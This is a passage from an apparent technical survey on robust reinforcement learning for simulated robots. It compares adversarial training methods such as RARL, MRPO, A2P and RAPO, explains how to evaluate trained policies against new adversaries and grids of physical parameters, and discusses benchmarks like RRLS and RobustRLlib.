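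Random noise would also produce new trajectories, but Tan and colleagues didn't test it. In the OA-TD3 experiments, random noise accounted for about 60% of the half-cheetah's gain but lowered nominal return on the other three robots. OA-TD3's adversary can't have supplied new trajectories directly, because it never acted during data collection. Tan and colleagues' robust agents never trained without an adversary, so they may have scored higher under attack simply because the nominal environment was unfamiliar.

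Regularisation has better support, at least for attacks on observations. A policy that reacts sharply to tiny changes in its observations may perform poorly even in normal conditions. Li and colleagues tested SA-PPO, which is PPO with a penalty on this sensitivity. The penalty raised nominal return from 3,081 to 3,518 on the hopper and from 5,227 to 6,315 on the humanoid. The standard deviation of the humanoid's return across episodes fell from 963 to 12, so much of its gain probably came from avoiding occasional bad episodes. Return did not improve on the half-cheetah or the ant.

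Weak baselines can exaggerate a gain. OA-PPO scored 3,135 on the ant, compared with 2,964 for its PPO baseline. Most runs in that study lasted 2 million steps, while Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO reached 5,381 on the ant after 10 million steps. The implementations differ, but OA-PPO's result may reflect faster learning rather than a better final policy.

Weak adversarial baselines can also make robustness seem to reduce normal performance more than it does. The OA-TD3 study retrained Tessler and colleagues' two action-robust methods and reported the better result. The nominal return was 705 on the ant and 1,461 on the half-cheetah, far below TD3's. The retrained methods also did worse than TD3 under the strongest attack on both robots, so they had lost nominal return without gaining robustness. Nominal return improved in Tessler and colleagues' own experiments with DDPG and in Pinto and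 colleagues' experiments with RARL.

OA-TD3's handling of conflicting gradients seems to matter most. Let $g_N$ be the policy gradient from the ordinary critic and $g_A$ the one from the adversarial critic. If they point in partly opposite directions, so that $g_N \cdot g_A < 0$, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each:

$$g_N' = g_N - \frac{g_N \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\,g_A, \qquad g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_N}{\lVert g_N \rVert^2}\,g_N$$

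With $g_N = (1, 0)$ and $g_A = (-1, 1)$, the plain average is $(0, 0.5)$, which doesn't improve the nominal objective. The projected gradients are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both objectives. Without projection, OA-TD3 lost about 65% of its nominal gain on the walker, 70% on the half-cheetah and nearly all of it on the ant, and its nominal performance on the hopper fell below TD3's. Whether robustness reduces normal performance can therefore depend on how an algorithm combines the two objectives. The study has no control with two ordinary critics, so it doesn't establish that the nominal gain requires an adversary.

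### Setting the weight

The weight on each objective, such as $p$, $\kappa$ or $\omega$, controls the trade-off most directly. In the OA-TD3 tests, $\omega = 0.6$ worked better against weak attacks and $0.4$ against strong ones. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses a temperature parameter for the same purpose.

Gradient projection can make the weight $\omega$ less effective. In the earlier one-parameter model, nominal return is highest at $\theta = 0$ and attacked return at $\theta = 1$. Between these values the two gradients are exactly opposed, so projection removes both and training stops. The final policy then depends on where $\theta$ entered that range rather than on $\omega$. Exact opposition is less likely in neural networks because they have many parameters, but a designer should still check that changing $\omega$ changes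 the policy.

Finding a good weight for a robustness penalty usually takes several training runs. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) recasts methods that add such a penalty as constrained optimisation. A fixed penalty weight corresponds to a fixed Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily violating the constraint is penalised. The paper's method updates the multiplier together with the policy, so it tunes the weight automatically.

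A designer with a minimum acceptable nominal return $c$ could use the same idea to enforce it:

$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{att}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{nom}}(\pi) \ge c$$

where $J_{\text{att}}$ is the return under attack. Training would maximise $J_{\text{att}} + \mu J_{\text{nom}}$, raising the multiplier $\mu$ whenever nominal return fell below $c$ and lowering it otherwise. A given $\mu$ corresponds to an adversarial share of $1/(1+\mu)$ per episode. Unlike Ayabe and colleagues' adaptive rule, this one would respond to nominal return itself.

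A constraint can also single out compromises that a fixed weight can't. In the route example, the short route earns 10 in nominal episodes and 0 under attack, while the safe one earns 8 in both. A robot that picks a route by coin flip averages 9 and 4. At $p = 0.2$ all mixtures of the two routes tie, and at any other share it is best to always take the same route. With $c = 9$, the coin flip is best.

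### Choosing which environments to train on

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, aim to improve average and worst-case return together by selecting the training data. Their method, MRPO, rests on a lower bound for the return in the worst environment $p_w$. Leaving out a penalty for large policy updates, the bound is

$$J(\pi, p_w) \ge \mathbb{E}_p\left[J(\pi, p)\right] - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\left[d(p_w, p)\right]$$

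where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $d$ measures how much the transition probabilities of two environments differ, from 0 to 1. Raising the average therefore also raises the guaranteed worst case, provided that the training environments are similar enough to the worst one.

The bound is too loose to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is 19,800 times $r_{\max}$, while no return can exceed 100 times $r_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative once the average distance exceeds about 1%. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace the factor with an adjustable number, which they also call $\kappa$, and measure distance by the difference in physical parameters.

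Each round of MRPO has four steps:

1. Draw 100 environments uniformly from the parameter range and run one episode in each.
2. Find the environments with the lowest returns.
3. Score every environment by its return minus $\kappa$ times its distance from the worst one.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the environments that score at least as high as the worst ones.

With $\kappa = 40$, for example, an environment 10 units from the worst environment stays in the batch only if the policy earns at least 400 points more there than in the worst one. The batch contains the worst environments, others like them, and distant ones where the policy does well. It leaves out distant environments with mediocre returns.

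Jiang and colleagues compared MRPO with domain randomisation and with training on only the worst 10% of episodes, using four seeds. The table gives the average return over the training range, then over the worst 10% of environments.

| Robot | MRPO | Domain randomisation | Worst 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,257 / 2,048 | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 |
| Walker | 2,065 / 1,878 | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 |
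| Half-cheetah | 2,537 / 2,167 | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 |
| Double pendulum | 9,185 / 5,137 | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 |

MRPO improved the worst cases on all four robots relative to domain randomisation. The hopper's average did not fall, but the walker's fell by 10% and the half-cheetah's by 15%. Training on the worst episodes alone gave the walker and half-cheetah lower returns than domain randomisation even in the worst environments. That method discards 90 of every 100 episodes, so the policy may have had too little data to learn well.

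Among fixed values of $\kappa$ on the hopper, 5 gave a better average return than larger values, and 60 gave the best worst-case return. Gradually raising $\kappa$ to a high value did best on both measures. However, MRPO has no separate nominal environment. Its average covers the whole parameter range, so a designer who cares most about one standard mass and friction still has to track the return at those values.

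### Adjusting the size of the perturbation

The designer can also vary the strength of the attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) began with Tessler and colleagues' blending adversary. When the adversary supplied a fraction of 0.2 of each action, nominal return fell clearly on the hopper and half-cheetah, while at 0.01 it stayed close to that of ordinary training. The stronger adversary mostly gave better relative performance when the robot's mass changed. Between 0.01 and 0.2, nominal return tended to fall as the fraction rose, but not steadily, which makes a good fixed value hard to find.

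Their method, adaptive adversarial perturbation (A2P), starts the fraction $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and adjusts it during training. Let $d$ be the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's, and $\bar d$ its moving average:

$$\bar d_j = \beta \bar d_{j-1} + (1-\beta)d, \qquad \epsilon_j = \epsilon_{j-1} + c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d_{j-1} - d)\,\sigma(|\bar d_{j-1} - d|)$$

where $c$ is a step size and $\sigma$ an increasing function. If the adversary's action is closer to the agent's than it has recently been, $\epsilon$ rises. If it is farther away, $\epsilon$ falls. The rule thus tends to even out how far the executed action moves from the intended one. The paper's text describes the opposite, a weaker attack when the two actions are close, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code. Neither version uses the agent's return.

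Liu, Kuang and Wang trained A2P with SAC on four robots, with five seeds each. A2P's learning curves in the normal environment stayed close to ordinary SAC's on most robots, while SAC with a fixed fraction did worse. A2P did best overall on grids of 121 combinations of mass and friction. Drawing the fraction at random was less robust than adapting it.

A test of different values of $\beta$ on the hopper casts some doubt on how much the adaptation contributes. With $\beta = 1$, the moving average stays at its starting value of zero. Every measured distance is then above the average, so by the formula $\epsilon$ can only fall to zero, which turns the method into ordinary SAC. That setting scored 2,973 without an attack and 2,566 under an attack on observations, almost the same as the best setting's 3,043 and 2,621. The test didn't vary mass or friction, so it doesn't contradict the results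 on the grids.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) sets the attack's strength separately in each state, so that the agent can still earn the worst-case return plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and nominal returns. If the agent could earn 1,000 without an attack and 200 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.5$ requires that it can still earn 600. The same physical push may therefore be allowed when a robot stands firmly but not when it is about to fall. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, agents kept their nominal performance, withstood a wide range of attack strengths, and outperformed agents trained at a fixed or randomly drawn strength.

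## How to test a trained policy

The return plotted during mixed training is hard to interpret, because it depends on the current adversary and the current adversarial share as well as on the policy. To find out what the policy has learned, a tester freezes its weights and measures four things separately:

1. its return in the nominal environment
2. its return against the adversary it trained with
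3. its return against a new adversary, trained on the frozen policy
4. its return over a grid of physical parameters, such as mass and friction, with no adversary.

### What each measurement can show

Nominal return shows whether the policy still does the original task and how much performance it lost compared with ordinary training. A policy with a perfect nominal return can still fail at the first disturbance.

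Return against the training adversary is mainly a check on the training run. A high score can mean that the policy is robust or that the adversary is weak, and as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, a low score can just mean that the agent is weak. It helps to run an ordinary agent against the same adversary, because if that agent's return also barely drops, the policy probably learned little from training against the adversary.

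A policy's return against the adversary it trained with can be misleading. In the RRLS benchmark, Zouitine and colleagues trained a half-cheetah against Tessler and colleagues' blending adversary, and it earned a return of 10,990 against that adversary. Without an adversary, its average return over a grid of friction and mass values was 1,389, compared with 2,351 for ordinary TD3. Its return in the worst cell of the grid was also lower than TD3's, and the same was true on the other four robots they tested.

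Training a new adversary against the policy gives an estimate of the policy's worst-case return within the attack limit. The new adversary should have the same limit as the training adversary, be able to alter the same things, and train until the policy's return stops falling. The estimate can only be too optimistic, because the adversary may have missed a stronger attack. Testers therefore need to train several adversaries with different seeds and settings, keep the most damaging one, and measure the policy's return against it again on new episodes.

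The number of attackers needed to test a policy depends on the attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tried 432 settings of one learned observation attack on agents trained with six methods. Most of the strongest 5% of settings against one agent were not among the strongest against another. Results also depend on the type of attack. One of the paper's simulated walkers kept a return of 4,701 under the strongest attacker of one type, but only 1,624 under the strongest of another. Testing all six methods took about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot, which is more compute than many researchers have. Those with less can at least put the same effort into attacking every policy and report how much they used.

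The test is also worth repeating at several attack strengths, including some above the training limit. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library for testing agents against false observations, includes a measure of the area under the curve of return against attack strength. The curve itself is more informative, since a policy that declines slowly and one that collapses just past the training limit can have the same area.

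The parameter grid tests the policy only on the physics parameters the tester varies, and it doesn't measure resistance to attack. A robot may walk well at every friction value on the grid and still fall when an adversary times its pushes to the robot's steps.

### Which conditions are unseen

The first three measurements use conditions that could have occurred in training. A new adversary may find pushes the policy never experienced, but those pushes stay within the same limit and act on the same parts of the body. Testing the policy on unseen dynamics requires conditions that neither the nominal nor the adversarial environment could produce.

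Whether a grid cell tests an agent on new conditions depends on how the agent trained. Suppose the standard friction is 0.8. A friction of 0.6 is new to an agent that trained only against pushes. If the adversary could set friction anywhere between 0.5 and 1.1, the agent could have trained at 0.6, so only values outside that range are new. The same applies to an agent trained with domain randomisation, so a grid that covers exactly its training range favours it over an agent trained at one friction value. The simplest solution is to extend the grid beyond every method's training range and report the inner and outer cells separately.

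*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) uses an early version of this separation. In its cart-pole task, the robust agent is trained to handle three pole lengths and tested on three others. The paper notes that researchers commonly choose both sets by hand. Testers should therefore fix the test conditions before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to keep only those that favor the new method.

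### Fair baselines and equal budgets

Each of four baselines rules out a different explanation for a good result.

The trained policy can be compared with four baselines. An agent trained only in the nominal environment shows whether the mixed training changed anything. One trained with domain randomisation shows whether an adversary is better than randomly varying the physics. One trained on random perturbations shows whether it matters that the adversary targets weak points. One trained only on adversarial episodes shows what the nominal episodes contribute.

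The random perturbations need to be the same size as the adversary's, and giving both the same maximum size doesn't guarantee this. A push drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has an average size of 0.5, whereas a trained adversary may push at full force most of the time. The comparison is fairer if the average sizes also match and some random pushes last for many steps, so that they don't cancel out.

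All agents should use the same number of simulator steps, including those that only train the adversary. With a budget of 10 million steps, and an adversary that uses 40% of it, the split looks like this:

| Agent | Nominal steps | Perturbed steps | Steps that only train the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0 | 10 million | 0 |
| Random perturbations, 25% of steps | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 0 |
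| Mixed, 25% of steps | 4.5 million | 1.5 million | 4 million |
| Purely adversarial | 0 | 6 million | 4 million |

The mixed agent itself trains for only 6 million steps, so its nominal return might be lower than the standard agent's just because it has trained for less time. Saving a copy of the standard agent at 6 million steps lets you check this without another training run.

Published comparisons don't always meet these requirements. Chen and colleagues test every frozen policy under the same conditions but train each method with its usual budget. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* lists ordinary SAC's score without an attack beside the other methods' scores under attack, on the grounds that SAC has no adversary. But researchers can train a new adversary against any frozen policy, including one trained with ordinary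 SAC.

### Choosing the share and counting seeds

The adversarial share has to be chosen on validation conditions separate from the test grid, because a share picked for its high test score may have scored well partly by luck. If five shares are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 200 points, the best of the five scores will be about 230 points too high on average.

A workable procedure is to train agents with shares such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, discard any share that loses too much nominal return, and keep the remaining one with the best validation score. The tester then trains new agents at that share with new seeds and runs the test grid once. The baselines need the same amount of tuning, which for domain randomisation means trying several parameter ranges.

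Vinitsky and colleagues kept validation and test conditions apart in this way, but their held-out tasks only recombine friction values from the validation range. A stricter test would also use values outside that range. In the observation-attack study with 432 settings, by contrast, the researchers chose each method's training settings by its performance against the full set of attacks. This probably makes all the reported worst-case results somewhat optimistic.

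The number of seeds determines how small a difference between methods the test can detect. If returns vary between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and two methods have $n$ runs each, the difference between their average returns has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. On RRLS's ant, M2TD3's worst-case return had a standard deviation of 649 over ten runs. If both methods vary this much, a difference has to exceed about 1,060 points to be twice its standard error with three runs each, 820 with five, and 580 with ten. More test episodes can't replace more training runs, because they measure the existing policies more precisely but provide little information about what another run would produce.

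Ten seeds per method is a reasonable default for simulated robots, and Vinitsky et al. and Zouitine et al. both used ten. Detecting small differences will take more seeds.

### Reporting the average and the worst cell

A policy can have a good average over the grid and still fail completely in one corner, or do relatively well in its worst cell and still be mediocre everywhere. In RRLS, training a half-cheetah with RARL instead of TD3 raised its return in the worst cell from −546 to −212 but lowered its average from 2,351 to 207. The RARL policy is the more robust of the two by the max-min criterion, but its average is so low that few people would choose it.

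The worst cell's score tends to be too low because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. If 100 cells all had a true return of 3,000 and each estimate had a standard error of 200, the lowest estimate would average about 2,500. Scoring that cell again on fresh episodes removes most of this error.

The order of averaging across runs and taking the worst score also matters. Suppose one training run scores 100 at low friction and 900 at high friction, and a second run does the opposite. Averaging the runs first gives 500 at both friction levels, so the worst score is 500. Taking each run's worst score first and then averaging gives 100, which is how either robot would actually perform at its worse friction level.

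### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented, for a simulated walker whose training adversary could push only on its torso. The second column shows each policy's score against the adversary that trained alongside the mixed policy. The third shows each policy's score against its own new adversary. The grid varies torso mass and friction, and the worst score is always at the lowest friction.

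| Policy (invented scores) | Nominal | Mixed policy's adversary | New adversary | Grid average | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 |
| Domain randomisation | 4,400 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,900 | 2,300 |
| Random pushes | 4,900 | 3,400 | 1,300 | 3,200 | 900 |
| Purely adversarial | 3,300 | 2,900 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 800 |
| Mixed | 4,800 | 4,500 | 900 | 3,300 | 500 |

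The mixed policy's nominal return fell by 4%, but nominal return alone provides no evidence that the policy became robust.

The mixed policy had mostly learned to handle one opponent. It keeps 94% of its nominal return under the attack in the second column, which makes it look by far the most robust, but a new adversary cuts its return to 900.

Testing only against new adversaries does not show the harm of dropping nominal episodes from training. The purely adversarial agent scores slightly higher on that test than the agent trained on both kinds of episodes, but it scores 1,500 points lower in normal conditions and 600 lower on the grid.

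The walker with mixed training beats the standard agent by 400 points on the grid average, but it is barely better at the lowest friction, so nearly all of the gain must come from other cells. The average alone would therefore overstate how well mixed training prepared the walker for unfamiliar physics, while the worst cell alone would wrongly suggest that the training achieved nothing.

Together, the columns suggest that the walker learned to resist its own adversary and handle some changes in physics, but not slippery ground, which pushes to the torso don't simulate. Training with random pushes gave better results against new adversaries and at low friction, had a slightly higher nominal return, and used no steps to train an adversary. The next experiment should probably let the adversary push the feet, or train the walker against several adversaries.

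### What RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium measure

Two public test suites cover parts of this procedure. RRLS contains six MuJoCo tasks, each with ranges for one, two or three masses and friction coefficients. It tests agents on a uniform grid over these ranges, keeps the physics constant through each episode, and reports average and worst-case performance. Zouitine and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps and ran five episodes per seed in every grid cell. The suite also includes RARL-style forces for training.

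The benchmark's main limitation as a test of unseen dynamics is that its standard test grid covers the same parameter ranges it offers for training. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 train on the full ranges, so the grid contains no values outside those they trained on. To test them on unseen dynamics, a researcher can train only on the middle half of each range. With three parameters, the middle halves cover an eighth of the possible combinations, which leaves seven-eighths for testing.

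RRLS also needs a separate test of nominal return. The hopper's standard torso mass is 3.53, but the range in its two- and three-parameter versions stops at 3.0, so the grid leaves out the standard robot. The suite can run a policy against the adversary it trained with, but the published comparison doesn't train new adversaries or test false observations or delays.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more variety, with over 60 tasks, including ones with robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. The user can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, either at every step or only occasionally. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and changes to the environment can alter the robot's body or its surroundings.

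The suite has two test modes. In "post-training" tests the disturbance appears only after training, while in "in-training" tests it is present throughout. When Gu and colleagues added random noise to a half-cheetah's observations or actions, PPO's performance dropped particularly fast in the post-training tests. But they tested the robust methods in-training. In one of those tests, the gravity acting on a simulated ant varied between one and two times its normal value while the agent was learning. These results show how well a method learns in a changing environment, but not how a trained policy would handle a change it had not encountered in training.

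The suite's usual score is the return in the environment where the agent is deployed, without a search for the worst case. One of its adversaries is a language model that receives the robot's state and reward and returns a falsified state. This adversary reduced PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range did, but it isn't trained against the policy, so good performance against it is weak evidence about the worst case. Users would have to add a newly trained adversary themselves, which is possible because the suite lets any algorithm control the disturbances.

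Neither suite tests delays between sensing and acting, according to Chen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. Schott and colleagues describe both as new and not yet widely used, so most published scores still come from each paper's own test conditions and can't be compared directly.

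## How well the policies cope with unseen dynamics

Pinto and colleagues ran the first mass and friction tests of RARL in 2017, with encouraging results. RARL did less well in later comparisons, which used more methods and stronger baselines. Very few of these studies varied how much normal and adversarial experience the agent received, so most of the evidence is about whole algorithms rather than the effect of that mix.

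### RARL's mass and friction tests

Pinto and colleagues trained every robot at the simulator's standard settings, then tested it under changed physics with no adversary present. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds and used ordinary TRPO as the baseline. They varied the torso mass of the half-cheetah (6.36 in training), the hopper and the walker (both 3.53), and the mass of the pendulum (4.89). They also varied friction for the three robots that touch the ground, and varied mass and friction together for the hopper and half-cheetah. They left out the swimmer because neither property affects it much.

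RARL's policies kept more of their reward than TRPO's as mass or friction moved away from the training value, and they did better at most combinations of the two. Pinto and colleagues plotted these results as curves and heatmaps, and their table of returns covers only the normal environment. There, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah against 5,093 for the best TRPO policy, and 5,854 on the walker against 5,418. On the hopper, swimmer and pendulum, the best policies from each method scored practically the same.

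The results have two other possible explanations. RARL probably used more simulation, because both methods trained for the same number of iterations but a RARL iteration also includes episodes that train the adversary. And without a baseline trained on random pushes or randomised physics, the tests can't rule out that any disturbance would have helped, whether or not an adversary aimed it.

### When a force can stand in for a modelling error

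RARL rests on the premise that an error in the simulator's physics acts like an extra force. For mass, it is possible to work out which force. Let $m$ be the torso's mass in training, $F$ the total force on it from the rest of the robot, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ the torso's own acceleration. In training, $ma = F + mg$. If the real torso is heavier by $\Delta m$, its equation of motion rearranges to

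$$ma = F + mg + \Delta m\,(g - a)$$

A force of $\Delta m\,(g - a)$ on the training torso's centre would therefore make it move like the heavier one. A heavier torso is usually also harder to rotate, and imitating that takes an extra torque. When the hopper stands still, $a$ is zero and the force equals the added weight, which is about 14 newtons downward for a torso 40% heavier than standard.

The hopper's adversary can't supply this force because it pushes on the foot. When the foot is on the ground, a downward push only presses it harder into the floor. An upward push takes load off the foot and reduces its grip, much as a slippery floor would. Pinto and colleagues' adversary learned to push upward while the hopper was on the ground, which reduced friction, and horizontally against the hopper's motion while it was in the air.

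Pinto and colleagues report that RARL's hopper improved both on slippery floors and with a heavy torso. If imitation were the whole explanation, the hopper should have improved much less with the heavy torso than on slippery floors. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice at recovering balance, which helps with many kinds of disturbance.

Training against an adversary's forces should work best for small errors in the dynamics that act where the adversary pushes, such as a slightly slippery floor under a robot whose feet it can push. It should fail when the error is larger than the adversary's force limit or acts on another part of the body. Forces at the foot can only partly mimic a weak motor. The missing torque is equivalent to an opposing torque at the joint, but two force components at the foot can't reproduce every combination of errors at the hopper's three joints. A biased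 sensor changes the robot's observations without applying any force. A delayed command does produce a torque error, but the error depends on what the robot was doing a moment earlier and can be as large as the command itself.

### The RobustRLlib comparison

The broadest test so far is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It has 273 perturbation settings. The main grid uses 220 of them to compare 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones, and 212 of these change the physics, including motor strength and wind. Half the settings are for online methods, which train in a simulator, and half are for offline methods, which train only on recorded data. Each method was trained with five seeds, and each frozen policy ran for 20 episodes per setting.

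On the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, the grid changes gravity, the robot's build or its motor strength by 10% at the mildest of four levels and by 40% at the strongest. The other tasks include a robot arm, a maze and a racing car. Chen and colleagues rescale each task's returns so that two reference returns score 0 and 100. One point equals about 33 units of reward on the hopper and 124 on the half-cheetah.

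Under the mildest changes in dynamics, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average than the standard ones. Under the strongest changes, the advantage fell to 5.1 points, and both groups scored much worse. In their earlier benchmark, Gu and colleagues also found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms.

These averages overstate what the robust techniques contribute, because the standard and robust methods are built on different base algorithms. Four of the six standard methods are offline, compared with eight of the 14 robust ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with its base algorithm wherever they had run both.

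| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the six standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, perturbs the environment | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Online, changes the learning rule or observations | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, learns from generated trajectories | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The first row averages only two methods, RARL and domain randomisation. Their average gain of 6.6 points has a 95% interval of 3.8 to 9.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between training seeds. The library has PPO and TRPO versions of RARL, but TRPO wasn't among the standard algorithms, which leaves RARL with PPO and domain randomisation with SAC. Chen and colleagues chart each method separately but tabulate only the averages for each type, so 6.6 can't be read as RARL's own gain. If domain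 randomisation had gained 13 points over SAC, for example, RARL would have gained almost nothing over PPO.

In the second row, part of the gain may come from longer training. This row includes ATLA, which trains against a learned observation adversary, and ATLA-SA, a version with memory and a smoothness penalty. Both trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them.

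### What the methods were designed for

Chen and colleagues also tested the hopper in another 44 settings, each with one kind of disturbance. The dynamics tests weakened the motors for a whole episode, weakened them gradually, varied their strength in cycles, pushed the torso, or added noise to the robot's movement. Domain randomisation with SAC was the best online method on these tests and under delayed commands, although its training contained no delays. ATLA-SA was best under perturbed actions and under the false observations it was designed for. RARL, which was designed for changed dynamics, didn't come first in any of these four groups.

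A method's intended purpose is therefore a poor guide to where it will do best. RARL's result also partly reflects how the benchmark was set up. Off-policy methods such as SAC generally scored higher than on-policy ones such as PPO on the walking and running robots, but lower in the maze and the car race. So a hopper trained with SAC and domain randomisation had an advantage over one trained with PPO and RARL because of the underlying algorithm, apart from any effect of the robust techniques.

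The tests also suited domain randomisation better than RARL. Domain randomisation varied gravity, build and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their standard values during training. The main grid changed the same kinds of properties, though by 20 to 40%, which was outside the training range. RARL's adversary could push the hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons. Raising gravity by 40% adds about 14 newtons to the weight of the torso alone, and the test pushes on the torso were 60 newtons. Training against a stronger adversary that acted on the torso might have worked better, but it might also have been unstable.

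Disturbances did more harm in combination. Chen and colleagues built a combined test for the hopper, using ranges from the training of a humanoid robot. The test changed friction, limb mass and motor strength, and added pushes, torque noise and delays of one or two control steps. They also built a combined test for an arm that pushes objects. ATLA-SA and the strongest offline method both fell below half their normal score on these tests. On the hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. A policy that can handle changes in mass and friction separately may still fail on a real robot that combines both with a slow control loop.

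### RAPO: altered physics in the critic's targets

Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), collects episodes in the nominal environment and varies the physics when it computes the critic's targets. From a recorded state and action, it simulates one further step under several settings of mass, friction and other physical parameters. The critic then estimates a value $V$ for each possible next state.

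RAPO then gives bad outcomes more weight by scaling the probability of each next state in proportion to $e^{-\eta V}$, where $V$ is the state's value. Suppose two next states are equally likely and have values of 100 and 60, so the ordinary average is 80. With $\eta = 0.02$, the worse state gets 69% of the weight and the average falls to 72.4. With $\eta = 0.05$, it gets 88% and the average falls to 64.8. RAPO limits this shift by capping the KL divergence between the new and old weights at $\epsilon$, which would be about 0.07 in the first example and 0.33 in the second.

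Kim and Sreenath use a standard duality result to turn the search over all permitted distributions into a search over the single number $\eta$:

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\rho)\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i q_i V_i \;=\; \sup_{\eta>0}\ -\,\frac{\epsilon + \ln\sum_i \rho_i\, e^{-\eta V_i}}{\eta}$$

where $V_i$ is the value of next state $i$, $\rho_i$ its original probability and $q_i$ its new one. The best $\eta$ differs between states, so a small network called AdvNet learns to predict it. This is meant to save a separate search for every sample, although the pseudocode still runs a short search to keep each prediction within the limit.

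A separate step reweights the simulators. If simulator $k$ has prior weight $w_k$ and leads to next states with average value $h_k$, its new weight is proportional to $w_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. For three equally weighted simulators with average values of 100, 90 and 60, $\beta = 0.05$ gives weights of 10%, 16% and 74%. Domain randomisation would keep each weight at one third. A second limit, $\kappa$, controls how far the weights can move from the prior.

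The trade-off with normal performance depends on $\epsilon$. Kim and Sreenath show that, for any fixed policy, the nominal return exceeds the robust return by at most a constant $C$ times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This also limits what the best robust policy $\pi_R$ can lose relative to the best nominal policy $\pi_N$:

$$J_{\text{nom}}(\pi_R) \ge J_{\text{rob}}(\pi_R) \ge J_{\text{rob}}(\pi_N) \ge J_{\text{nom}}(\pi_N) - C\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

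Quadrupling $\epsilon$ therefore doubles the largest possible loss. The argument assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which a neural network won't.

RAPO's KL limit rules out next states that the original distribution never produces, so RAPO can give more weight to the worst simulator in its collection, but it can't simulate a floor more slippery than any in that collection. The formal protection therefore also doesn't extend beyond the training range, where the evidence for good performance is experimental.

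### RAPO's results

Kim and Sreenath scaled the walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times their standard values, treating 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. They used five seeds and compared RAPO with PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes from randomised environments. Inside the training range, RAPO's returns stayed close to PPO's. Outside it, RAPO kept most of its return, while PPO collapsed, domain randomisation declined more slowly, RARL was unstable and EPOpt was stable but cautious. RAPO also did best on the ant, half-cheetah and hopper. Friction above the standard value made no difference to any method, so that half of the friction test doesn't show which method is more robust.

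Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting of simulators made the walker less robust, and removing both made it the least robust. Without them, RAPO reduces to PPO on evenly weighted simulators, so this comparison is good evidence that emphasising bad outcomes improves robustness. Increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 raised the ant's normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62, but increasing it to 32 brought no further gain.

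A harder test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a weight on a flexible cable. Training covered weights up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The test doubled both limits, as well as the range of the random forces and torques.

| Method | Crashes outside training range | Tracking error outside it (cm) | Tracking error inside it (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
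| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's error outside the training range was about a third lower than that of the next best method. The real difference may be larger, because Kim and Sreenath measured error only on flights that didn't crash, which favours the methods that crashed most. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights, which can't produce rates of 12% or 16%. RAPO had no crashes, but with 20 flights its true crash rate could still be up to about 14%, so it was clearly safer than PPO but not clearly safer than domain randomisation.

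### AD-RRL: practising on generated bad trajectories

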